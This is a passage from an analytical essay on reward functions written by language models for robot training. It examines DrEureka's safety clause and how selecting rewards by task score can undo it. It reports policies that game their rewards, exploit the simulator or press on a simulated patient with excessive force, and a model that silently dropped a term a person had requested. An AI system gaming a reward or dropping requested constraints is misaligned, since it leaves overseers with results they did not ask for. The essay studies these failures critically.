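which *falls* as the object spins faster. Just above the threshold it subtracts 1, as much as the reward can pay for a perfect orientation. At 5.5 radians per second it subtracts 0.007, and at 6 practically nothing. The code penalizes a narrow band of speeds and lets anything faster go free. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the search had no reason to object. Ma and colleagues use another version of the same reward to illustrate how flexibly Eureka edits its code, and the penalty there has the same inverted shape with a threshold of 0.5.

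In another of Eureka's examples, a person gave feedback in plain words on a running humanoid. The model's first draft of the reward function already penalized energy use, joints at their limits and falls. But the function's arguments included scales for an energy cost and a joint-limit cost, and a cost for "death". The model could have taken the penalties from these names, which weakens the example as evidence that it would add them on its own.

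The same conversation shows problems that such penalties miss. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. After the person complained, the model added terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, and the next policy waddled like a duck with its torso very low. The model then added a penalty for a low torso but dropped it in the next rewrite, which dealt with hopping, and the person had to ask for it back. The model can therefore lose a term the person requested, even after adding it, when it rewrites the function.

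The unrequested penalties do not appear every time. Eureka's printed reward for opening a cabinet with a robot arm has three positive terms and no penalty.

These examples come from GPT-4. Coding agents in 2026 often don't write rewards from scratch and can take penalties from existing code. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) document more than 70 simulated experiments in which Claude, as a coding agent, improved a four-legged robot's walking on rough ground. The human instructions were brief, such as to tune two learning algorithms or consult public code. The agent adjusted the usual penalties on torso height, tilt, contact force and torque. It also copied four gait terms from a public implementation: diagonal steps, even air time, symmetry between the legs, and foot contact when the robot has no command to move.

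The agent knew the standard terms but not the right weights for them. In its first attempt with the copied terms, it set the weights for height and tilt at 10 each and the weight for contact force at 0.1. The average reward was −0.85, and every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. Heavy penalties in a summed reward make this kind of collapse more likely. Yet the best configurations of later rounds again used weights of 10 for height and tilt. In those rounds, the agent was trying contact weights of only 0.01 and 0.02 and had increased the reward for following speed commands. Khandelwal and Gupta's results support the view that a penalty's weight can't be judged apart from the other terms, although here the agent found the balance by running dozens of experiments rather than by writing all the terms together.

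Newer models can also get natural posture by having the robot imitate a reference motion, which is a planned sequence of poses. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 19 tasks on four simulated robots, with general tools for writing rewards and training policies but no prescribed method. The model created a reference motion in 16 of the tasks. A reward for following the reference motion controls height and tilt without separate penalties, and it also encourages smoothness if the planned motion is smooth.

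How much this helps with smoothness depends on the robot. Li and colleagues compared how abruptly the commands varied with the unguided model and with their own system, which prescribes reference motions and a procedure for revising them. The unguided model's commands were smoother than their system's on three of the four robots, but about 400 times rougher on the Unitree Go2, the robot closest to DrEureka's Go1. When the same model worked in the style of Eureka, with rewards but no reference motions, the commands were rough on all four robots. That version searched only two rounds of two candidates, far fewer than the original Eureka, and the measurements don't show whether its rewards lacked smoothness penalties or gave them too little weight.

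## What the clause changes in the trained robot

Ma and colleagues tested the safety clause on the running task by training a simulated Go1 separately on the reward written with the clause and the reward written without it. They used no domain randomization. They then ran the trained policies on a real Go1 along a 5-metre track in the lab.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Distance on the track (m) |
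|---|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Without the clause | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over repeated trainings and trials. Without the clause, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With it, the robot walked most of the way down the track on average, though 29% slower than in simulation.

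Even in simulation, the policy trained without the clause ran with three feet and the hip dragging on the ground. Ma and colleagues describe this as exploiting the simulator, but don't analyse why it fails on a real floor. Friction is a likely reason. When the simulator's physics are fixed, a dragging hip slides in much the same way at every step, so a policy can rely on that sliding. On a real floor the hip may catch, and a robot whose body is already on the ground has little room to recover.

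The clause may also have slowed the robot. In simulation, the robot was 0.13 m/s (about 7%) slower with the clause, but the paper reports three training runs per configuration, so a gap that small could be due to chance. Chance in training is a poor explanation for the difference on the real robot, which is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations.

This test measures only speed and distance in numbers. A short description, some snapshots and a video describe or show the quality of the movement.

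### How much domain randomization adds

Ma and colleagues then put the reward generated with the clause through the rest of DrEureka, which used the same reward code to train policies under many physics settings. They ran all the policies on the same track.

| Reward | Randomization during training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | None | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Clause | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
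| Clause | Ranges chosen by human engineers | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Clause | The full bounds from stage two | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Clause | Random ranges within the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| Clause | Ranges chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Clause | Ranges chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand-written | Ranges chosen by human engineers | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |

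Randomization with GPT-4's ranges raises the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s, and the best policy reaches 1.83 m/s. The robot that fell also had a speed of 1.83 m/s in simulation, but this is a coincidence.

In DrEureka's headline result, its policies ran 34% faster and travelled 20% farther across several surfaces than the human design in the last row. This gain comes from the whole pipeline, not the clause alone. When both rewards are trained with the human engineers' ranges, the clause reward gives 1.35 m/s and the hand-written one 1.32 m/s. The full system's average policy is 0.34 m/s faster than the human design, but 0.31 m/s of that appears only once GPT-4 also chooses the ranges. The clause reward does seem to improve consistency on its own, since under the engineers' ranges the robot's speed varies much less than with the hand-written reward, and it travels farther.

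The headline comparison also slightly favors DrEureka. Its best policy comes from the best of 16 sets that Ma and colleagues had already tried on the real robot. Its average policy beats the human design by 26% on the lab track. The policy trained with the human design also had to learn a range of speeds, whereas the reward written with the clause targets only 2 m/s. Ma and colleagues say that the exact ranking matters less than whether an automatically designed policy works on the robot at all.

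The table doesn't include a reward written without the clause but trained with randomization. Leaving randomization out of both arms was the right way to isolate the clause's effect under fixed physics. But nobody uses DrEureka without randomization, which might have removed the dragging gait by itself. If friction differs from one simulated robot to the next, a hip that slides easily on one floor sticks on another, so training would favor lifting it. Or the policy might have learned to drag its hip over a wide range of floors. The clause's effect in the finished system could therefore be anywhere from zero to the full 1.66 m/s, and the published runs don't narrow that range.

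### Fifteen of sixteen policies

A clause in the prompt does not protect a robot from bad choices later in the pipeline. The clearest evidence comes from two tests in which Ma and colleagues kept the reward written with the clause and changed only the information GPT-4 received when choosing the randomization ranges.

In one test, the language model received only the names of the physical parameters, without the bounds from the second stage. In the other, it received the much wider ranges that the system searches to find those bounds. Some of these ranges are absurd for a Go1, which is less than a metre long. They allow its centre of mass to shift by 10 metres and gravity to change enough to cancel out entirely.

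In each test, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately tripped the controller's motor protection, which cuts the power. Ma and colleagues counted these runs as 0 m/s and 0 m, so the average speeds were 0.09 and 0.08 m/s. If the 15 all scored zero, the remaining one must have run at about 1.4 m/s in one test and 1.3 m/s in the other. So in each test one set of ranges happened to be sensible, and with it the clause reward produced a usable robot.

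A reward that penalizes abrupt commands can still lead to jerky policies like these, because it affects the robot only through training, and training can fail. The training curves for these two tests were poor, which Ma and colleagues attribute to badly chosen ranges. A policy that has hardly learned anything can move jerkily and collect very little reward, and the penalty doesn't prevent anyone from running it on a robot. Motor protection did stop the policies in these tests, but it is an enforced limit and would have worked without any clause.

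Less extreme choices also hurt performance. Ranges picked at random within the proper bounds gave 0.98 m/s, slower than no randomization. Ma and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, a search that samples ranges, tests the resulting policies on the robot and moves towards the best ones. The robot never walked when the search started without the bounds, but it reached 1.46 m/s when the search started within them. All of these policies were trained on the same clause reward, and their speeds on the real robot ranged from 0 to 1.83 m/s.

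### What exactly the test removed

*Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (2024), the project page by Ma, Liang and colleagues, calls safety instructions "critical" for rewards safe enough to deploy. The test supports that for the clause as a whole, on this task and without randomization, but it provides much weaker evidence about the safety wording itself.

The problem is that the shorter prompt lacked the posture targets as well as the wording about the real world and smoothness. Someone who only wanted a good-looking run in simulation might well have included those targets as part of describing the task.

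The evidence suggests that the posture targets caused most of the change. Both rewards penalize abrupt commands, but only the clause reward has terms for height and tilt, and a robot that drags its hip scores poorly on them. The raised hip can be traced to these terms in the code and then to the numbers in the prompt, but it can't be traced to the sentence about the real world in the same way.

Even this effect depended partly on luck. The clause did not ask for the reward terms to be multiplied, which is what makes crouching lower the reward so much. In a weighted sum, the same posture terms might not have stopped the robot from dragging its hip.

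Luck is a wider problem here, because Ma and colleagues present one final reward per prompt. The standard deviations in the first table measure how much *policies* trained on the same reward vary. They don't include the variation between reward searches, which can be large. Suppose we knew only that one of the two rewards produced a walking robot and the other a falling one. Even if the clause made no difference, the walking robot would come from the prompt with the clause half of the time. Reading the reward code makes the result far more convincing, but only for the posture terms, which can be traced to the prompt.

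The test with and without the clause covers unnatural movement but not overexerted motors, the other problem the clause was meant to address. The paper's histogram of hip torques measured on the real robot compares two ways of choosing the randomization, with the same reward for both. Policies trained on GPT-4's ranges used less torque than policies trained on the full bounds, probably because the full bounds include very high friction and so teach the robot to push hard. The reward written with the clause has no torque term, so there isn't much reason to expect the clause to affect torque directly. Torque with and without the clause could still have been compared in simulation, even though one of the robots couldn't run in reality.

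For the other two tasks, there is no test of the clause at all. The cube results show that policies trained with a clause can work on a real hand:

| Design | Rotation in 20 s (radians) | Time until the cube falls (s, at most 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |

The best policy turned the cube 2.9 times as far as the human design. (The paper's introduction gives this as "nearly 300% more", but the table gives 190% more.) The average policy turned it 44% farther than the human design but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human design never dropped it. If safety includes not dropping the cube, the average policy was less safe than the human design despite the clause. A version without the clause might have done worse, or the same.

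On the yoga ball, the robot stayed up for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, with a tether, and 10.7 seconds in a simulator with changing physics and repeated pushes. Ma and colleagues had no earlier human design for comparison, and they did not try a prompt without the clause. This is a pity because the ball prompt has the most general safety wording of the three, with no guidance on torso angle or leg movement.

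### How to separate safety wording from posture targets

The experiment that would settle this is not complicated. It needs four prompts for the same task:

| | No posture targets | Posture targets |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety wording** | Run forward at 2 m/s. | Run forward at 2 m/s, with the torso level and at a height of 0.34 m. |
| **General safety wording** | Run forward at 2 m/s. The policy will run on a real robot, so it should be safe and steady. | Both additions. |

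If a general sentence is enough, the bottom left robot should walk. This would be the most useful result, since anyone can add such a sentence without knowing the robot. If walking depends only on the posture targets, both robots in the right column should walk and both in the left should fall. If only the bottom right robot walks, both parts are needed, perhaps because the model gives a height term a large weight only when the prompt mentions hardware. I expect the posture targets to matter most, but a model newer than GPT-4 could well choose a sensible height from the general sentence, or with no hint at all.

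The original clause also includes requests for a minimal action rate and for legs that avoid the ends of their range. These requests are for specific behaviours, so they fit neither column. They could go into all four prompts or into none, so that their presence doesn't vary with that of the numbers.

Each prompt needs several complete reward searches. With three searches per prompt, a clean split in favour of a given prompt (all its robots walk and all the other prompt's robots fall) would happen by chance once in 20 times. With five, it would happen once in 252. Retraining one reward with new random seeds doesn't help, because it still tests only one reward. At up to 80 training runs per search, five searches for each of the four prompts would take up to 1,600 runs. That is a lot for a single robotics paper but not unreasonable for a method that others are supposed to rely on.

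Researchers could first compare the rewards themselves, which takes much less compute because it needs no training. They would have the model write a few hundred rewards from each prompt, then count how many contain a height term, a torque term or a penalty on abrupt commands, and record the weights. If the general sentence changes neither the terms nor their weights, it is unlikely to change the trained robot.

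The final policies should then be trained twice, once with fixed physics and once with the same randomization ranges for every prompt. DrEureka's ranges would not work because they can change with the prompt. The measurements should include torque, action rate and foot impacts, both in simulation and on the robot, because the simulator still provides plenty of torque data when a policy falls at the starting line and yields none from the track.

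### Results since DrEureka

Nobody appears to have run this experiment or repeated DrEureka's. The 2025 and 2026 studies below vary many aspects of how models write rewards, but none tests the same prompt with and without a safety clause on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, reports DrEureka's speeds in its section on reward functions but cites no replication of them there.

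*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of its own, on nine tasks and several reward-writing methods, and only four clearly helped. Many of the 30 had looked good to the people who proposed them, often with an experiment to support them, so a result from one robot on one task is a weak guide to the next task. The study includes its own implementation of DrEureka, but all of its experiments are in simulation, where the clause seems to make the robot slightly slower. Testing the clause there would not show whether it helps on a real robot.

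AnyBipe, with its coding restrictions, comes closest to a second case on hardware. Yao and colleagues trained policies for three two-legged robots and tested them on one real robot, the six-jointed P1. In a 30-second trial, the best policy walked at 0.86 m/s when commanded to walk at 1.0, turned at 0.06 radians per second when commanded to turn at 0.10, and did not fall. It stood still for only 5.8 of 30 seconds. The reward term for standing still was −5.35 in the training simulator, −6.16 in a second simulator and −11.20 on the real robot, so both simulators understated the problem.

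This can't be credited to the restrictions in the prompt, because there was no version without them. A policy trained on a human-written reward also helped train the P1, and only policies that passed a safety check in simulation went onto the robot.

The safety check is more informative than the walk because it shows how often policies fail even though the prompt asks for safety. Yao and colleagues ran it on 240 samples per robot. A policy fails the basic check if the robot falls or exceeds its joint or torque limits. A stricter check also fails policies that trigger warnings, such as those for a high action rate, high total torque or too much tilt.

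| Robot | Pass the basic check | Pass without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 58.7% | 26.2% |
| Unitree H1 | 65.4% | 18.8% |
| Turin humanoid | 52.9% | 15.4% |

Between a third and a half of the policies failed the basic check, and roughly three quarters or more received a failure or a warning. Not all of these are cases of a model ignoring the prompt, because falls count as failures and the samples include early rounds, before the model had received any feedback. Still, policies failed often enough that the request in the prompt can't be treated as a guarantee.

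Yao and colleagues conclude from this table that better initial prompts lead to higher pass rates, but the robots differed as well as the prompts. The H1 has the higher pass rate on the basic check, and the P1 has the higher rate on the strict one. The P1's test was also easier because it left out self-collisions and foot contact forces.

A reward can also work on hardware without a clause, as *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed. Language models wrote rewards for a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand has to keep an object off its palm and rotate it, sometimes while facing downwards. The task description mentions regrasping and repositioning the object, but it does not ask for smooth or gentle movement or mention a real robot. Field and colleagues replaced the reward in an existing human-designed system and kept everything else, including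 the training curriculum and the transfer to the real hand.

| Reward written by | Full rotations per trial | Time until the trial ends (s, at most 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

On the real hand, the rewards written by all three models beat the human-written reward on average over ten household objects. The human reward had several overlapping terms for smoothness and favoured slow, cautious movement. The policy trained on it held the object longer than the models' policies in simulation, but for less time on the real hand. Field and colleagues suspect that the faster policies had learned to react to small changes in contact, which real touch sensors report more smoothly than simulated ones. If so, asking for slow and steady movement in the prompt might have made this hand perform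 worse.

This result shows that a language model can write rewards that work on real hardware without being told about safety, but I would not take it as evidence against clauses for a running robot. A hand mounted on a stand can drop things but can't fall over. The models were also given a penalty for trials that end early, which they could scale freely, and human engineers had already done the hard work on the transfer to reality. No one reported motor effort or wear.

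Text2Touch also reports a kind of prompt experiment that has not been done for safety clauses. Field and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt across five models, with 100 rewards for each combination. GPT-4o's best reward gave 0.17 rotations per trial in simulation with Eureka's original prompt, and 5.46 with a prompt that included an adjustable bonus and penalty and a full list of the available variables. Small changes to a prompt can evidently determine whether a reward works. A safety clause could plausibly do the same, but the four versions did not differ in safety wording.

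Some newer systems build similar requests into a larger search. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model plays several roles. In one, it invents unusual rewards that must be physically plausible and respect "numerical safety constraints". In another, it looks for problems such as oscillating actions and smooths them out. On six simulated tasks, the system scored 2.49 on average and Eureka scored 1.46, where 1 is the score of the human-written reward. These scores don't show whether the requests made any movement gentler, because they measure only how well the robot does the task, and the system combines the roles with a shared memory of the best rewards.

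A clause's effect also depends on whether the language model follows it, which is less certain for unusual robots. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports that generated rewards are brittle and often don't follow the text instructions, particularly for bodies such as four-legged robots with wheels. It instead has the model write code for rough movements of the body and feet, which the policy then learns to imitate. Policies trained this way worked on a real robot. GPT-4 turned "0.34" into a sensible height term for the Go1, a much more familiar robot with public reward code, but it may not do as well for a robot that few people have written about.

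## How choosing rewards by task score can undo the clause

A safety clause goes to the model that writes the rewards, but that model does not choose among them. The worry about this can be set out in four steps:

1. The clause affects which rewards the model proposes.
2. The task score decides which proposal survives each round.
3. The task score does not measure safety.
4. So wherever a penalty term costs task performance, the search favours proposals in which that penalty is weak or missing.

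Ma and colleagues make this argument about plain Eureka and offer the clause as the remedy. But DrEureka still picks the winner of each round by task score, and it returns the highest-scoring reward from all rounds. Judging by the printed reward code, the clause almost certainly affects the proposed rewards. The rest of the argument holds for only some tasks and penalties.

### What the three task scores count

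| Task | Score per time step | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Running | exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25) | Running at exactly 2 m/s |
| Cube | Rotation speed, cut off at 0.25 rad/s | Turning the cube at 0.25 rad/s or faster |
| Yoga ball | 1 | Staying on the ball |

None of these scores includes torque, action rate, posture or contact force. They indirectly reward one kind of safety, staying on the ball, because each score is summed over the episode and a robot that falls off early loses the points for the remaining steps.

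The cube score stops rising at 0.25 radians per second, so a violent policy that spins the cube at 2 scores no higher than a gentle one that turns it at 0.25. As long as a gentle policy reaches 0.25, choosing rewards by score does not favor dropping the penalties that keep it gentle.

The running score has no such plateau, and below 2 m/s any extra speed raises it. If it gave full marks for any speed above 1.6 m/s, a slightly slower and much gentler run would tie with a violent one, and a measure of gentleness could break the tie. This change would take a line or two of code, but someone would have to decide what speed is fast enough.

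### The running score and the robot that fell

Ma and colleagues' test of the clause provides real speeds to put into the formula. In simulation, the policy trained without the clause ran at 1.83 m/s on average and the one trained with it at 1.70 m/s:

- Without the clause: exp(−(1.83 − 2)² / 0.25) = exp(−0.116) ≈ 0.89
- With the clause: exp(−(1.70 − 2)² / 0.25) = exp(−0.36) ≈ 0.70

The policy that fell face-first at the real starting line scores 28% higher on this measure than the one that walked. If the two rewards had been candidates in the same round, the search would probably have kept the one that produced the falling policy.

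The calculation scores the mean speed, which is not the same as averaging the scores. Speeds one standard deviation below and above the mean give scores of 0.82 to 0.94 without the clause and 0.51 to 0.87 with it, so a lucky training run with the clause could outscore an unlucky one without it.

The two rewards also never competed, because they came from separate searches with different prompts. In a DrEureka search, the model writes all 16 candidates with the clause in its prompt, so the choice is between rewards that follow the clause closely and rewards that follow it loosely. The numbers show which kind the score favors, but not that choosing by score ever removed a penalty.

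### Sixteen chances to leave a penalty out

Choosing rewards by task score can undo the clause even when the model rarely omits it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model includes a requested torque penalty in 95% of its rewards. The chance that all 16 candidates in a round include it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so in 56% of rounds the search would have at least one candidate without the penalty to choose from. Over five independent rounds, the chance of at least one omission would be 98%.

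The candidate without the penalty is chosen only if it has the highest task score in its round. The chance of that ranges from one in 16, if omitting the penalty makes no difference to the score, to certainty, if omitting it always gives a decisive advantage. For most penalties the chance is probably much closer to one in 16, because candidates written from the same prompt differ so widely for other reasons. A gap of 0.19 in the running score is large, but it is small compared with the spread in a round where the best reward succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.

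The feedback between rounds can also weaken penalties, because it includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard any component that barely changes during training. A penalty that works from the start barely changes either. If a robot never reaches its joint limits, the logged joint-limit factor in DrEureka's running reward would stay flat, just as a useless term would. The advice is also to rescale any component much larger than the others, which may include a strong penalty.

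Choosing rewards by task score can drop a safety penalty in one round, but the penalty can return in the next because the clause stays in the prompt. In DrEureka's pseudocode, every round samples from the task description, the clause and the feedback together. The running reward printed in the paper won its search and still has a term for each of the four things the clause names. Selection did not undo the clause in that case, although a rejected candidate may have had stronger terms.

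Some evidence also counts against slow erosion over many rounds. If a search gradually removed everything that doesn't raise its score, its rewards should come to resemble the score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, on a scale where 0 means both lead to the same best behaviour and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds, by at most 0.06. These prompts had no safety clause, and the benchmark's own reward is not identical to its score, so the test is indirect.

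### A penalty that the search made stronger

In the yoga ball task, the feedback led the model to raise the weight of the penalty on abrupt commands from 0.1 to 0.5. Dividing the penalty totals in Ma and colleagues' log by the weight and the episode length gives the average action rate per step.

| Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 / (0.1 × 11.45) ≈ 1.1 | 72.17 / (0.1 × 237.5) ≈ 3.0 |
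| 0.5 | 6.52 / (0.5 × 11.45) ≈ 1.1 | 808.2 / (0.5 × 904.0) ≈ 1.8 |

Training made the commands more abrupt under both penalty weights, but much less so under the heavier one. The longer episodes don't explain the difference, because at the point in training when the robot stayed up for roughly 100 steps, the action rate was already 3.1 under the light penalty and only 1.3 under the heavy one. The task score was also higher under the heavy penalty, so selecting rewards by task score favored keeping it here.

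The model raised the weight for a partly mistaken reason. It wrote that the smoothness component needed more optimization, and the component's logged total had grown 55-fold during training. But the action rate had less than tripled, and most of the growth came from the robot staying up 21 times as long.

The final ball reward uses the same formula with a weight of 1. If it comes from the same search as the logged rewards, later rounds strengthened the penalty further.

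Choosing rewards by task score pushes each penalty towards the weight that works best in simulation, which isn't always zero. In *MAPL*, a method for training simulated four-legged robots on a language model's comparisons of behaviour, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the influence of smoothness and measured the result with a hand-designed reward that mainly rewards following speed commands. The robot failed to improve without any reward for smoothness, and performance also dropped when smoothness had too much influence. For action rate, the best simulated weight is well above zero, though it may not be enough for a real robot. For motor heat, which the usual simulator doesn't compute, the best simulated weight is zero or close to it.

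### High scores for bad behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026, offers the broadest evidence so far on how often a search by score produces behaviour that nobody wanted. It compared six published methods. Four rank their candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal, one uses a vision-language model's assessment of video, and one doesn't rank them at all. Two of the study's authors then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally.

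The raters scored 75 clips as high on completion, and 11 of those (15%) as very unnatural. The problem was concentrated in the harder tasks. For simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's target reward. The raters found all nine unnatural, and some of these robots moved forward by flailing.

To check whether the training or the score was at fault, the study tested two hand-written policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as high as the trained policies. A score with this defect doesn't distinguish walking from hopping, however carefully the model writes its rewards.

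The worst case was a robot arm that has to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The benchmark's reward does include terms for contact force, but it adds them to terms for reaching the right spot, and evidently the rest of the sum outweighed them. Adding a safety term to the task score therefore doesn't guarantee safety either, since points earned elsewhere can offset it, just as they can in the reward.

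BIRD did not test safety clauses. DrEureka is not among the six methods it compared, and a safety instruction is not among the 30 design choices it tested. But one of the four choices that clearly helped is relevant to such clauses. Training produces many versions of a policy, and a search has to decide which version represents a given reward. The study got better results by taking the version that did best under the candidate reward itself, so any penalties in the reward affect which version is chosen. Using the highest task score reached at any point during training, which ignores the penalties, brought no clear benefit. The study measured task performance and not gentleness, but giving penalties more influence in this way did not reduce performance.

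Its authors expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The arithmetic of the 16 candidates supports this, because a better search is more likely to find the rewards that score highest, including the one in a hundred that ignores the clause.

### AnyBipe's check before the robot

DrEureka lacks a systematic way to choose policies for the real robot, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. AnyBipe includes one. Yao and colleagues rank the 16 policies of each round by multiplying scores for how long the robot stays up, how well it follows the commanded speed, and how well it follows the commanded turn. Users can add their own weighted measures, which could include smoothness. The top three policies then run in a second simulator, where a program applies the basic and strict safety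 checks. Only policies that pass the basic check go onto the robot.

To find out how far this program can be trusted, Yao and colleagues judged the simulated behaviour themselves and compared the verdicts.

| Robot | Passed policies that people also judged safe | Safe policies that passed | The same two figures for the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 100.0% and 92.6% |
| Unitree H1 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 93.3% and 84.0% |
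| Turin humanoid | 97.6% | 96.1% | 83.8% and 93.9% |

These are good figures for a handful of thresholds. The weakest is for the strict check on the Turin humanoid, where about 37 of 240 policies passed and the people disagreed with about six of those passes. The program and the people both assessed only simulated behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the passed policies would have been safe on hardware.

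The check can give a clause only limited support because it runs after the score has picked the top three policies, so a gentle policy in fourth place never reaches the robot. Only 15.4% of the Turin policies passed the strict check. If passing were unrelated to rank, all three chosen policies would fail in 61% of rounds (0.846³). If the system checked all 16 policies first and then ranked those that passed, it would have none to rank in only 7% of rounds (0.846¹⁶), though it would need some extra simulation.

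The check also only partly determines which reward survives. In AnyBipe's pseudocode, the highest-ranked candidate becomes the template for the next round whether or not it passed. The accompanying text sets a stricter rule for the reference policy, an existing policy that guides later training, which can be replaced only by one that passes. Otherwise, safety affects the next round through feedback that lists the failed tests.

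A check of this kind might well have kept DrEureka's robot from falling. The hip dragged on the ground in simulation too, and a simulator can output torso height and contacts, so the check could have detected the problem without a language model.

### Judging the behaviour from video

Some faults are harder to express as thresholds. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RDA, that replaces the task score in the search with marks from a vision-language model, GPT-5. The model splits the instruction into smaller steps, then uses videos of each trained policy to give every step a mark between 0 and 1 with a written reason. Each round selects the reward with the highest average mark, and the reasons are added to the next prompt.

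In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package, which counts as a success because the package arrives. RDA's early policies also succeeded every time, but they did so by leaning on the box with the torso, and they scored only 0.30 out of 1 on an automatic rating of how well they followed the instruction. A search by success rate cannot improve on policies that already succeed every time. RDA's judge scored the step about placing both hands on the box 0.5 and described the fault. The model then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so that pushing with one hand or none brought no reward for progress. In later rounds the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

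| | Follows the instruction | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 table-top tasks, Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 table-top tasks, RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks, as one would expect if following the instruction lowers success and Eureka's search avoids that loss. On two tasks, they also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Adding the video analysis raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. It changed both how the winner was chosen and the feedback, so the effect of changing the selection standard alone is unknown.

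The ratings came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which also judged from videos, so anything both models miss won't be reflected in the ratings. The human raters in the BIRD study were less impressed, though they saw different humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. None of the methods they rated, including RDA, was consistently both successful and natural on those tasks.

BIRD also compared a video judge with the benchmark scores directly. On policies with high scores, the judge's marks were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human raters' by about 0.23. The judge was thus least reliable on the policies a search has to choose between at the end. The human raters' completion ratings agreed well with the scores for simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the tasks with patients (0.36), where success depends on contact that the camera barely shows. Viewers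 can't see even a force of 3,000 newtons in a video, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving judges the relevant measurements along with the pictures. For safety, these would include force, torque and action rate.

The study's own method, ERA, has two versions that differ only in the signal used to rank the candidates. One uses the benchmark's reward, and the other uses a vision-language model that is given both video and simulator readings. They finished first and second among all the methods compared. Replacing the task score with the model's ratings evidently reduces task performance, but not by much. Whether it improves safety depends on what the model is instructed to rate, and ERA's model rated only task completion.

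### Putting the clause in the judge's instructions

A language model can also compare two runs from recorded numbers, without video. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues gave a model a description of the desired behaviour and the speeds, heights, tilts and foot contacts from pairs of runs, then asked which run in each pair was better. They trained a second network to predict these preferences and added its predictions to the ordinary reward at every time step. The preferences therefore shape training directly, while the penalties already in the ordinary reward stay in place.

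A single overall verdict is a crude measure. LAPP's training assumes that 15% of the answers are random, which would make about 7.5% of them wrong. When Chen and colleagues tested LAPP's way of asking with another model, the verdicts matched a hand-designed reward only 68% of the time. Their own method, MAPL, asks about speed, stability and smoothness in separate prompts and takes the majority of several answers. Its accuracy was 88% for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness.

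The wording of MAPL's questions would serve quite well as a safety clause. It describes a torso that stays very close to a given height, little rolling and pitching, and small changes in commands. Chen and colleagues gave the same descriptions to a judge and to a model that wrote reward code from them. In simulation, the robots trained on the judge's preferences followed speed commands more accurately and held their height and tilt more steadily than those trained on the written reward code.

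This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two places for a clause, but other factors could have affected the result. MAPL rewards the robot for the *change* in its predicted score from one step to the next, and it performed substantially worse without this feature. Chen and colleagues also don't describe any repeated search that would have let the reward-writing model correct its first attempt.

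Moving the clause to the judge's prompt still leaves a person to decide how much safety counts. MAPL adds up its three predicted scores using hand-chosen weights: 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability, and 0.1 for smoothness on easy ground or 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Smoothness therefore counts least, even though the model gets smoothness comparisons right most often.

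## Penalties in the reward compared with enforced limits

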